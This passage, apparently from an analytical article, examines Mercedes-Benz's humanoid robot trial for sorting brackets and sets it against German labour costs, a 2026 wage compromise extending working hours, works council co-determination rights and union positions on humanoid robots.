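When Mercedes-Benz began working with Apptronik in 2024, it said it was interested in humanoids because they could take over physically demanding and repetitive work and because it was having difficulty finding "reliable workers", Quartz reported. Jörg Burzer, then head of production, later told WardsAuto that it was important to choose "repetitive and hazardous" tasks for the robots.

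Sorting brackets is repetitive, but less obviously strenuous or hazardous. Small brackets weigh little and gloves protect against sharp edges, though reaching into deep bins all day can strain the back and shoulders. The job therefore only partly fits Burzer's description, and Mercedes-Benz may have chosen it mainly because it suited the robots.

The argument about labour shortages has also weakened in Germany. Mercedes-Benz was trying to cut labour costs in 2026. In mid-November, days after DeepMind published the trial result, it froze investment in the country and considered which plants it could still afford. WinFuture's *Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the company, its works council and the union IG Metall reached a compromise in early December, but their governing bodies still have to approve it. All German production plants would stay open and receive more than €7 billion. In return,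 employees would work 37.5 hours a week instead of 35 without extra pay, until the end of 2031 at the latest.

The agreement makes human labor cheaper relative to humanoids, though WinFuture's account does not mention them. The longer week reduces the cost of an hour's work by 6.7%, before counting cuts to bonuses. In the cost example, the hourly cost falls from $60 to $56, and the cost of a kit picked by a worker falls from 83 cents to 78. Mercedes-Benz would save about as much per kit as it would by raising a robot's share of correct kits from 96% to 99.9%.

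The hours involved are also far more than humanoids could replace soon. If all of the roughly 108,000 employees in Germany worked the extra 2.5 hours, they would add about 270,000 hours a week. Matching that would take about 10,000 robots, each working 80 hours a week at a third of a person's speed, even if robots could do every job in the company. For the next few years, wage agreements and car sales will probably affect jobs at Mercedes-Benz much more than Apollo 2.

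Ergun Lümali, head of the company's general works council, called preventing plant closures the most important goal of the negotiations. Neither the works council nor any Hungarian union is known to have commented publicly on the bracket trial.

In July 2026, IG Metall published a fact sheet on humanoid robots and ten questions for works councils as general preparation for such projects. Its *Publikationen* page lists them under a heading about whether the robots mean job losses, relief or control. The union's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guide for employee representatives, calls AI necessary to strengthen German industry and a possible basis for skilled work, but warns of risks in the workplace.

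Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, Mercedes-Benz needs the works council's agreement before it introduces equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. That could include a robot that records its surroundings while people work nearby. If a rollout substantially changed a plant and put many employees at a disadvantage, the company would also have to negotiate compensation. Hungarian works councils must be consulted on new technology but can't block it, so Mercedes-Benz could introduce the same robot in Kecskemét with fewer conditions than in Sindelfingen.

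AK Europa calls for training before jobs change, clear liability for physical errors by AI-controlled machines, and negotiations between employers, workers and the state over new forms of work with AI. The American car workers' union, the UAW, focuses on money. It "wants a cut", according to the headline of Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026).

Conflict with workers can start well before a robot replaces anyone, because companies need them to help train and test it. mind's *Germany*, an article on labour relations at Tesla, reports that the carmaker wants employees at its factory near Berlin to help test its Optimus humanoid while the union IG Metall is challenging the works council elections there in court. Before any larger trial at Mercedes-Benz, it would be useful to agree on who records demonstrations, what happens to the recordings and which jobs those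 workers can move to.
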